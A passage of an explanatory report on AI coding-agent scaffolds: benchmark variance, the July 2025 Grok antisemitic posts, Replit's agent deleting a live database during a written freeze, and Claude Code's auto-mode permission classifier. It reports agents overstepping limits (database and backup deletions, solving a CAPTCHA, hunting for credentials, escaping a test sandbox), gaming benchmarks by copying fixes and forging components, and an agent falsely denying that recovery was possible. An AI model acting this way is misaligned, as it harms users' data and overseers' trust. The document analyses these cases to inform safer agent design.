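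The scaffold had a clearer effect on cost, though this also depended on the model. On the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Each task solved with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, though Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks.

These costs build up because the scaffold sends the whole conversation again at every step. If p is the length of the fixed instructions, g is the number of tokens that each step adds and n is the number of steps, the total input is roughly:

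```
total input ≈ n·p + g·n²/2
```

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a scaffold with short instructions can use more input tokens than one with long instructions if it takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps per task and added about 1,308 tokens per step, while mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and added about 1,037 tokens per step. The formula gives about 8.8 million input tokens per task for Claude Code and 10.4 million for mini-SWE-agent, even though Claude Code's fixed instructions are twenty times as long.

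### A worked example: the same table, two answers

Comparing different models on the hard tasks can lead to opposite conclusions about how much of the score is due to the scaffold. The table gives the average number of tasks solved, out of 45, across all runs that Liu and Han report for each combination.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
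| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 | 23.7 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |

In the first two rows, changing the scaffold changes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's result by at most 3.5 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5's by at most 1.7. Switching between the models changes the result by 23 to 27 tasks, whichever scaffold is used.

To turn this into shares, each result can be divided into four parts:

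```
result(m, s) = overall mean
             + effect of model m
             + effect of scaffold s
             + interaction of m and s
```

The effect of a model or scaffold is the difference between its average and the overall mean. The interaction is the variation these effects don't explain, such as when a scaffold helps one model and hurts the other. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Opus 5.5, the overall mean is 24.5 tasks and the variance of the six results is about 161. The model accounts for 99.1% of that variance, and the scaffold and the interaction for about 0.4% each.

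The last two rows show the opposite result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview solve the same number of tasks on average across the three scaffolds, so the choice of model accounts for 0% of the variance. The choice of scaffold accounts for 17%. The interaction between model and scaffold accounts for the other 83%, because OpenCode is the best scaffold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the worst for HY4-Preview.

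Some of that interaction is noise. HY4-Preview solved five more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode in the first run, but the same number in each in the second. Even so, the example explains much of why Zhang and colleagues disagree with Liu and Han. With the same scaffolds, changing the pair of models moved the model's share from 99% to zero. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of similar strength, for which the model's share has to be small.

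### Other sources of disagreement

Some of the reported gaps come from the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark by passing the task to the agent and collecting the result. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Anyone who saw only the lower score would wrongly blame the scaffold.

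A benchmark can also be too easy to show differences between scaffolds. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired SWE-bench Pro and ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on all 642 remaining tasks. GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points across the scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Both models solved about 96% of the tasks or more in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. Inkling, the weakest model, scored 7.5 points higher in OpenCode (91.6%) than in Pi (84.1%).

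Dan and colleagues also divided up the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The task explained 31.7%, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction of model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between individual attempts. Because each combination of model and scaffold had only one counted attempt per task, this remainder mixes chance with any tendency of certain scaffolds to suit certain tasks.

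Multilingual office work produced much larger gaps between scaffolds for some models. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in Claude Code, OpenClaw, Hermes and Codex on 67 tasks, such as writing a contract review from documents in several languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds.

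These figures need cautious interpretation because the main score is each combination's best run out of up to three, not its average. Counting the best of three attempts on each task separately narrows the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from about 22 points to 14. Models also do not always do best in their own developer's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 did, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher in Hermes than in OpenAI's Codex.

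*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that model and scaffold interact. It reports tests of 22 pairings on three benchmarks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra depended on the scaffold. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31, while in Pi, Claude Opus 5 solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. GPT-6 Astra also solved more of these tasks in Pi, at $4.66 per task, than in DeepSeek's scaffold, at $19.94 per task.

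Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much results vary by chance. Liu and Han, using a different benchmark, found that a rerun changed the count on 45 tasks by at most three. By that standard, Claude Opus 5's loss of 17 tasks is much too large to be chance, but its lead of five over GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands is less certain.

The researchers read the logs and found how some of these interactions arise. Pi's shell sets no default time limit on commands, and a total of 34 Pi runs on two of the benchmarks ended with a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell calls in Pi, and Pi was its best scaffold on two of the three benchmarks.

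In one task that the researchers followed closely, Kimi K3 did not set a time limit on its command. In both Pi and openJiuwen, another scaffold in the study, it wrote a script that left an image editor waiting for input indefinitely. OpenJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error, after which the model found the missing "quit" instruction and passed. Pi returned no error, and the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. A default time limit matters mostly for models that do not reliably set their own.

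OpenHands has a rule that stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. The rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. The same model did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. A benchmark would count the 48 stopped runs as failures of Kimi K3 with OpenHands, and readers could not tell from the score alone whether the runs would have succeeded with a clearer error message.

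### What a pass rate leaves out

A pass rate records whether the final result passed the tests, but not how the agent produced it. Liu and Han found that in early runs with internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). Agents using Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han report these counts by model, not by scaffold, so the counts don't show whether some scaffolds made copying more likely.

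Copying also raised the scores. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The researchers discarded all of these results and enforced the ban on internet access through the network settings instead of relying on the prompt.

Dan and colleagues had a similar problem in an earlier version of their benchmark, where a leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes held up once they blocked GitHub. They also stopped relying on an instruction not to edit the tests and added code that restores the test files before grading.

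Even with the network closed, some agents that could not download a software component they needed forged one outside the files they were supposed to change. The forgeries passed when the grader ran in the agent's own container but failed when it applied the agent's changes to a fresh copy. Dan and colleagues graded the scaffold swaps in the same paper only in the agent's own container, so a run with a forged component could have counted as a success.

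A higher score can also reflect conduct that the developer would not want. Li and colleagues describe an online shopping task in which GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of these scaffolds then ended the run, which scored 0. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent the model a general message to continue working, and did so again when the model stopped a second time. The model then installed speech recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed the test and scored 1.

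Neither the model nor openJiuwen's developers had planned this outcome. The message was fixed text for unfinished work, and the code that sent it could not recognise a step that should be left to a person. It changed the outcome this way in only one of the benchmark's 120 tasks, so it would hardly affect an average score. But the difference between the scaffolds would matter considerably to the operator of a website that relies on CAPTCHAs.

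Liu and Han come closest to measuring conduct when they compare which files the agents edited. On their scale, 1 means that two attempts changed exactly the same files. The average was 0.80 for a rerun, 0.79 for a scaffold swap and 0.74 for a change of model, so the model had more influence than the scaffold on where the edits went. The comparison covers only the source files left changed at the end, not the commands the agent ran, the data it read or any permissions it tried to get around.

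Pass rates also do not measure the range of actions an agent is permitted to take. In another test, Liu and Han removed the shell from Claude Code, so Claude Opus 5 could edit files but not run commands. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 with the shell. On a developer's own machine, the same change would prevent the agent from using the shell to install software, delete folders or publish code.

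## Grok in July 2025: changed prompt lines and the posts that followed

In July 2025, a fault at Elon Musk's company xAI added eleven old instructions to the input of its chatbot, Grok. This was a much smaller change than a scaffold swap, which changes prompts, tools and limits all at once. Within 16 hours, Grok's account on the social network X had published antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler, although none of the instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler. xAI blamed the instructions and described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

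### How the account built a reply

X users call Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and its replies appear publicly in threads where anyone can write. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 public threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025 and found that users often asked it to judge political disputes.

From xAI's description, the process was roughly this:

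```
context = system_prompt + thread + user_post
reply   = sample(model, context)
```

The thread can contain strangers' posts as well as Grok's own earlier replies. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that a system prompt is supposed to take precedence over what users write. An instruction in the system prompt to match the thread's tone weakens this protection because it lets strangers' posts influence the reply.

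### From the update to the apology

Two prompt changes overlapped that week. In the public one, xAI edited the system prompt it publishes on GitHub over the 4 July weekend. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a new instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were complaining of a shift to the right by the morning of 8 July.

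The other change was not public, but xAI described it afterwards in a statement reproduced on a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot. The update unintentionally caused obsolete code to start adding the eleven instructions to the input. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and switched off the account's replies at about 3:13 PM.

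The best-known post came after a user asked Grok to respond to someone who appeared to celebrate the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025), Grok's reply pointed to that person's Jewish surname and invoked Hitler approvingly. In other posts, the account called itself "MechaHitler". Reuters' *Musk's AI firm deletes posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot* (2025) reports that xAI removed posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism.

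The company's explanation changed over the following days. xAI first referred to updating the model "where training could be improved", in a statement quoted in PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025). On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed the code update, according to Gold's CNN report, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The later account deserves more weight than the first statement because it is much more detailed and followed an investigation, but it is still the company's own account.

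### The lines that xAI blamed

xAI identified three of the eleven instructions as responsible:

- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It asked for bluntness towards a particular group of people.
- Another concerned the post that Grok was answering. It told the model to understand the post's tone, context and language, and then: "Reflect that in your response."
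- The last asked for a certain style: "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". It also told the model not to repeat information from the original post.

xAI said these lines led the model to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The company found the lines through ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether each line did harm alone or only in combination with the others.

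Another of the eleven added instructions called for "truth-seeking and neutrality". All eleven were requests, and the model's output on 8 July did not satisfy this one. The text did not rank neutrality above or below being engaging.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so those prompts did not include everything the model received. A different line, which xAI did publish, permitted the model to be "politically incorrect", but xAI did not list it among the causes. According to Neumann and colleagues, the company deleted that line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July.

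### Testing xAI's explanation

xAI's claim about the model could mean that no change to the model set off the episode. The timing supports this. The replies went wrong within hours of the code update, and xAI reported no change to the model that night. In the notation of the agent loop, B changed while the weights θ stayed the same.

The end of the episode is limited evidence that the eleven instructions caused the posts, because xAI changed several things in quick succession. It switched off replies, deleted those instructions, edited the published prompt and announced a ban on hate speech "before Grok posts on X". PolitiFact reports that Grok 4 also replaced Grok 3 on 9 July. xAI reran the threads that had triggered the bad replies, which is a much better test than waiting to see whether they returned, but it reported only that the problem was solved and gave no counts.

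The evidence does not establish another reading of the claim, that the model contributed nothing to the content of the posts. The instructions did not supply the idea that a surname explains a person's conduct, or the praise for Hitler. These came from the model's training, the threads, or both. Czopek similarly concludes that Grok's instructions and the material it draws on probably both played a part.

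The threads explain some of Grok's behavior. CBS News reports that users thought Grok was taking information from far-right troll accounts. It also reports that Grok posted several admissions that it had misidentified the person in the flood post, but then kept posting antisemitic comments about her, sometimes later in the same conversation. In those cases, the thread already contained both a correction and the earlier abuse, and an instruction to reflect the context does not specify which of the two the model should follow.

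Grok's own posts may have made this worse. If a thread contained one of its hateful replies, the next input included that reply as part of the context to match. That reply could then make further hateful replies more likely, even without new provocation from a user.

### Separating the text from the model

Separating these causes would take an experiment that changes one of them at a time. Let H be the event that a reply contains hateful content, s the usual system prompt, ℓ the added lines and t a hostile thread. The baseline is the combination that occurred on 8 July:

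```
baseline:              p_θ ( H | s + ℓ + t )

without the lines:     p_θ ( H | s + t )
with a mild thread:    p_θ ( H | s + ℓ + t₀ )
with another model:    p_θ′( H | s + ℓ + t )
```

Here t₀ is a mild thread on the same subject, and θ′ stands for the weights of a different model. Each comparison would need many samples.

Suppose that Grok 3 gave these numbers of hateful replies per 1,000 (the figures are invented):

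| | Mild thread | Hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added lines | 0 | 2 |
| With the added lines | 1 | 40 |

Deleting the lines prevents 38 of the 40 hateful replies, and making the thread mild prevents 39. Most of the hateful replies require both the lines and the hostile thread, so 95% and 97.5% can't be treated as separate shares of the result. If a different model gave 3 hateful replies with the same lines and thread, changing the model would prevent 37. The lines, the thread and the model would then all be causes, and a company could truthfully report that deleting the lines had solved the problem. If the different model gave 38 hateful replies, the lines and thread would be dangerous with more than one model, and xAI's account would look much stronger.

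xAI reported ablations of the lines but no test with another company's model. It also wrote that the episode affected no other service that uses a Grok model, though this may refer to the shutdown and not to the faulty replies. If it refers to the replies, it is a kind of scaffold swap, in which the same model behaved acceptably elsewhere. Those services also lacked the threads on X, so the comparison would not isolate the lines.

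The most direct test would be to give the eleven lines to the model that produced the posts, but outsiders can no longer do this. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which compared answers from Grok 3 in February 2026 with answers from Grok 4.3 in July, reports that Grok 3 has since become unavailable. Outsiders could still try the lines on other models, but only xAI could run the test on the original, provided it kept the weights.

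The same audit gives some reason to suspect that Grok has a learned tendency to mirror users. The assistants were asked about gun control after conversations in which users had revealed their views on abortion, and only Grok's answers mirrored the user's identity on abortion. The audit tested a later model, a year after the incident, and could not establish why Grok behaves this way. Migliarini and colleagues also found that users got past Grok's safeguards simply by giving it a tone or persona. Their data cover seven months, so the eleven lines cannot explain all of these cases unless the cases cluster on 8 July.

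### What prompt edits do under test

The New York Times ran a more controlled test of Grok's prompts. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok refused to say with the 16 May prompt and named the left with the 6 July prompt.

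Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke" and promised to fix it. By 11 July, edits to its prompts had moved more than half of its answers to the right, as Musk wanted, but about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Most of the answers that moved left concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses without these prompts gave more neutral answers, so the prompts did affect the answers.

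The test is limited evidence about 8 July. If the reporters took their prompts from the published history, their versions lacked the line that Willison found missing from it. Successive prompts also differed in several lines. The Decoder's account mentions no reruns, so some of the smaller changes in the results could be due to chance.

Researchers have also edited one of xAI's prompts. For *Don't Change My View* (2025), they wrote a variant of the published Grok 4 prompt that was biased towards a conservative Christian worldview but kept the original's structure and tone. The results suggest that the study's method for auditing ideological bias, developed on short prompts, also works on a long commercial one. But the researchers added this bias deliberately, so the study doesn't explain how lines about tone and style led to content in July that nobody had asked for.

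*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared political requests built from fixed templates with requests that a language model had written. It varied the users' messages and left system prompts unchanged. Across 18 settings meant to be neutral, Grok 4.3's answers averaged 0.36 points from neutral with the templates and 0.05 with the model-written requests. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 0.48 and 0.07. Both models reacted to the wording, but the resulting political leanings were not consistent between them. A developer who tested a new system prompt line on one model could therefore be wrong about its effect on another.

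### The unauthorised change of May 2025

An earlier incident had a more direct link between prompt and output. Someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement summarised in The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Grok then brought up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The Decoder's later article attributes the change to an employee who had added text on that subject, so the prompt supplied the topic. xAI restored the old prompt and began publishing its prompts on GitHub. Neumann and colleagues also call the July change "unauthorized", but xAI's July statement describes an unintended effect of a code update, not an employee acting without permission.

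### What xAI changed afterwards

xAI deleted the eleven instructions, restructured the code around the bot and added monitoring and further checks before release. Its statement describes extensive testing whenever a new model is connected to the account, including tests of the system prompt on different kinds of X users. The July fault came from a code update with no new model. Tests that run only when the model changes would have missed it.

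xAI did not explain how the announced ban on hate speech works. If it is a filter on finished replies, it would operate outside the model, though the filter could itself be a learned component.

The revised prompt also asked Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias in the media and on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. One version also told Grok never to "parrot the crap from context", nearly the opposite of the line about reflecting a post's tone. xAI deleted that instruction on 15 July.

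By then, Grok 4 also had problems. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. xAI responded by adding another prompt line, which asked for answers based on "independent analysis". As with the eleven old instructions, xAI could choose every word of the new line but had to run the model to find out its effect.

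## Replit in July 2025: a written prohibition and a deleted database

In the same month as the Grok posts, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it in writing to change nothing. The lines added to Grok's prompt had led to content they did not specify. The Replit user's instruction prohibited exactly what the agent did, but no code enforced it.

Replit runs a browser-based service for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and an agent writes it. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs that he had founded, and posting about the project on X. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

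### The freeze and the deletion

A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a program. Software teams often enforce one by locking the code, but Lemkin's "code and action freeze" consisted of messages to the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

It is less clear how often Lemkin repeated the prohibition. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the account from Lemkin's own company, mentions eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings follows a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

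On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some queries returned no data. It could do so because the app had a single database for both testing and live use, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr admits it had never thought the testing and live databases would be the same.

The agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. Tom's Hardware attributes these numbers to the agent's messages, and SaaStr repeats the same figures.

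The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr calls the false answer a lie. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports a simpler explanation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said the agent had no access to the right internal documentation.

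Lemkin kept using the service. On 20 July he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit, and The Register quotes his complaint that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

### What the confession is worth

Many headlines came from the agent's apology, in which it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure", said it had "panicked" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. These messages are weak evidence of why the model issued the commands, because it produced them afterwards in reply to leading questions. Lemkin had asked whether it deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", so his question already contained most of what the agent then admitted.

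The Stack's *The other side of the AI coding boom* quotes one message that began, "You had protection in place specifically to prevent this." Lemkin had no such protection. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) similarly describes the freeze as a protective measure, which could lead readers to think that some mechanism had failed.

Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell whether the instruction was still in the model's input when the deletion happened. An automatic summary could have dropped it after more than 100 hours of work, as can happen in the coding agents described earlier. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database and wrote that this "should never be possible".

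The freeze and the rule about asking first were instructions that the code did not enforce. The code allowed the agent to write to the live database, so the agent could delete it, and whether it did depended on the model's output. In the material Lemkin has published, nothing specified what the agent should do when a query came back empty. The closest thing to an enforced safeguard was the copy of the data saved by Replit's platform, which remained after the deletion despite the false statement that it was gone.

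### What Replit changed

Masad announced a set of changes on 20 July, and NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The changes differ in what they prevent:

| Change | Harm it rules out | Harm it only makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | The agent deletes live records through Replit's built-in connection | Live data is lost when the user publishes an update, or through a bug in the published app |
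| Better backups and one-click restore | None | A deletion is permanent |
| Internal documentation for the agent | None | The agent gives false answers about recovery |
| Planning-only mode | The agent edits the project while the mode is on, provided that code blocks the edits | The agent starts changing things when the user only wanted to talk |

The separation of databases is the strongest of the four. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and the agent reads live data through a replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. A command to delete every record in the replica fails regardless of how the model phrases it or what the user has told the model.

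Changes can still reach the live data by other routes. If the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes it from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could lose data, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval. But many of Replit's customers are not programmers, and someone who renames a column and misses the question about the rename loses the column's contents. The published app also needs to write to the live database. The agent wrote that app, so a faulty "delete account" button could erase the wrong customer's records with no further action by the agent.

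Replit also introduced the split gradually, starting with new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Under the older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy shared one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

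Replit's *Production Databases* describes restoring the live database to a chosen moment, which also discards whatever customers entered after it. If an agent deletes records at noon and the owner notices at six, the owner has to give up six hours of orders or merge them back by hand.

Replit (2025) says it released planning mode on 5 September. Replit's *Plan mode* describes a switch that lets users discuss a project without modifying its code or data, and a button that approves the plan and starts the work. Replit's *Plan vs build mode* instead describes planning "without a separate mode" and advises users to say so if they want a plan and no implementation. In that second version, the user is making a request, as Lemkin did with his freeze. Neither page explains what would block a write while the switch is on. Mistral Vibe's plan mode is easier to assess because its published code allows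 writes only to the plan file.

SaaStr doubted from the start that a planning mode would be a true freeze. During a freeze, a team may still want the agent to run tests or investigate a bug, and the agent has to leave planning mode to do either.

### A deletion that included the backups

A 2026 case resembles Lemkin's, except that the agent also deleted backups. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the customer lifeof_jer, describes how Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the customer's data. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the production database and all the backups stored at the same level. This account comes only from the customer, who blames both Cursor and Railway.

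When asked, the agent again produced a confession, this time listing the safety rules it had broken. Written rules were still unreliable, even with a newer and much stronger model.

The two cases differ most in what the agent's access covered. Replit's saved copy survived the agent's commands, so Lemkin could roll the database back. At Railway, one request could delete both the data and the backups. Fixing this would have required both separating development from production and storing the backups where the agent's credentials (the passwords or keys it acts with) could not delete them.

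### "The model is never the control"

Security practitioners now treat this as a general rule. In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance for companies that run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises it. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that "the model is never the control".

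The pattern they consider most important is *default-deny* for tool calls, where the scaffold refuses every call unless a rule permits it. This avoids the weakness of the Codex rule against `git push`, which had to cover every way of writing the command. A default-deny list has to cover only the calls the agent needs, and if its author forgets one, the scaffold safely refuses it.

Three of their other recommendations apply directly to the two deletions. The first is to keep backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. The second is to refer high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is. The third, from AWS's *Agentic security*, is to give each agent its own temporary credentials, limited to its task.

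Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* gives the same advice to teams that tell an agent not to access production. AWS and Cloudflare sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in this advice, but it also follows from the worst-case test for enforcement.

Moving a rule into code helps only if the code is sound. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached outside systems that their test environment was meant to block. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported the incident that August, and an SC Media commentary recounts it. In that commentary, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, recommends that teams attempt the forbidden actions and confirm that the controls stop them before giving an agent access to anything important.

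### What narrow access costs

Narrow access also removes useful work, because a permission rarely separates the helpful use of a command from the harmful one. Suppose Lemkin had wanted the agent to correct one executive's email address in the live database. Two commands in SQL, the standard database language, look almost the same:

```
UPDATE executives SET email = 'ana@example.com' WHERE id = 417;

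UPDATE executives SET email = 'ana@example.com';
```

The first command corrects one record. The second lacks the final condition, so it overwrites the addresses of all 1,206 executives. An ordinary database permission to update that column allows both commands, so withdrawing it to block the second also blocks the first.

A finer check could refuse any command that would change more than ten records. It would stop the second command, but it would also refuse a legitimate repair of 300 badly formatted addresses. Unless the check kept a running total, the model could still overwrite all 1,206 addresses one at a time. Each refinement lets the model do more useful work but adds code that someone has to get right.

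Replit's customers ran into this drawback after the split. In the forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user with database experience going back to 1989 wanted to turn a free-text field into a fixed list of options. This requires converting the live data at the same moment as the code changes, usually with a custom script. He could find no way to do it, only the button that publishes the whole app. Replit now guides users through such changes when they publish, but according to its documentation, changing a column's type can fail if the existing values do not convert. Publishing also still leaves out some database features, such as triggers (actions the database runs automatically).

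Some users look for ways around the barrier. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a customer accepts the reasons for the split but finds it annoying during rapid development and asks how to go back. One reply suggests connecting the published app to the development database. That would put live data back in the database the agent can modify, as it was when Lemkin lost his data. Another user reports having the agent write a script that copies development data into production, at least on the older infrastructure. If that report is right, the agent could still change live data there by writing a script that uses a connection the user supplied.

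## Claude Code's permission checks: from human approval to a trained classifier

After its agent deleted a customer's live data, Replit took away the agent's ability to write to live databases. Anthropic can't do quite the same with Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer and can usually access whatever the user can. Claude Code's original safeguard was the user's approval, which it requested by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

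Hand-written code blocked every shell command until a person approved it, but that person had to recognize which commands were dangerous. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a trained classifier approves or refuses commands instead. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August, and later for every plan.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

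A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they examine commands less closely than plans, although a plan may also contain more to object to.

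Users' settings are better evidence because they show people removing the check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with `python`, and a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission checks.

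OpenAI had the same problem with Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of the company's own users allowed every command beginning with `python`.

### What the check has to catch

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved. It calls many of them *overeager*, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. Three examples adapted from the log show the pattern:

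- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
- A user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's.
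- An agent that hit a login error searched configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

None of these cases involves an attacker, and each action is a plausible step towards what the user asked for. A written rule could forbid deleting branches on the server, but it would also block deletions the user wanted. The check has to compare the action with what the user authorised, which is hard to write as code.

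### A tool call's route through auto mode

Each tool call goes through a fixed sequence of steps. In outline, leaving out several exceptions:

```
if a deny rule matches:                    refuse
if an ask rule matches:                    ask the user
if a narrow allow rule matches:            run
if the tool can only read:                 run
if the call edits a file in the project:   run
if stage_1(user messages, calls) allows:   run
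if stage_2(user messages, calls) allows:   run
otherwise:                                 refuse and give the model a reason
```

Read-only tools, such as those for reading files and searching text, are on a fixed allowlist. Edits inside the project, except to some protected files, skip the classifier because the user can review and undo them with version control.

Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow rules, such as the one for `python`, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply.

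Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier is a general language model with a long prompt, and it works in two stages. In stage 1, it answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Only the calls it flags go to stage 2, where the same model gets the same input but reasons before deciding.

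In the March design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Code removes the agent's explanations so they cannot lead the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

Without the removed text, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent asking to delete job abc123 found that name in a list or made it up. Even so, Anthropic found that including the text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

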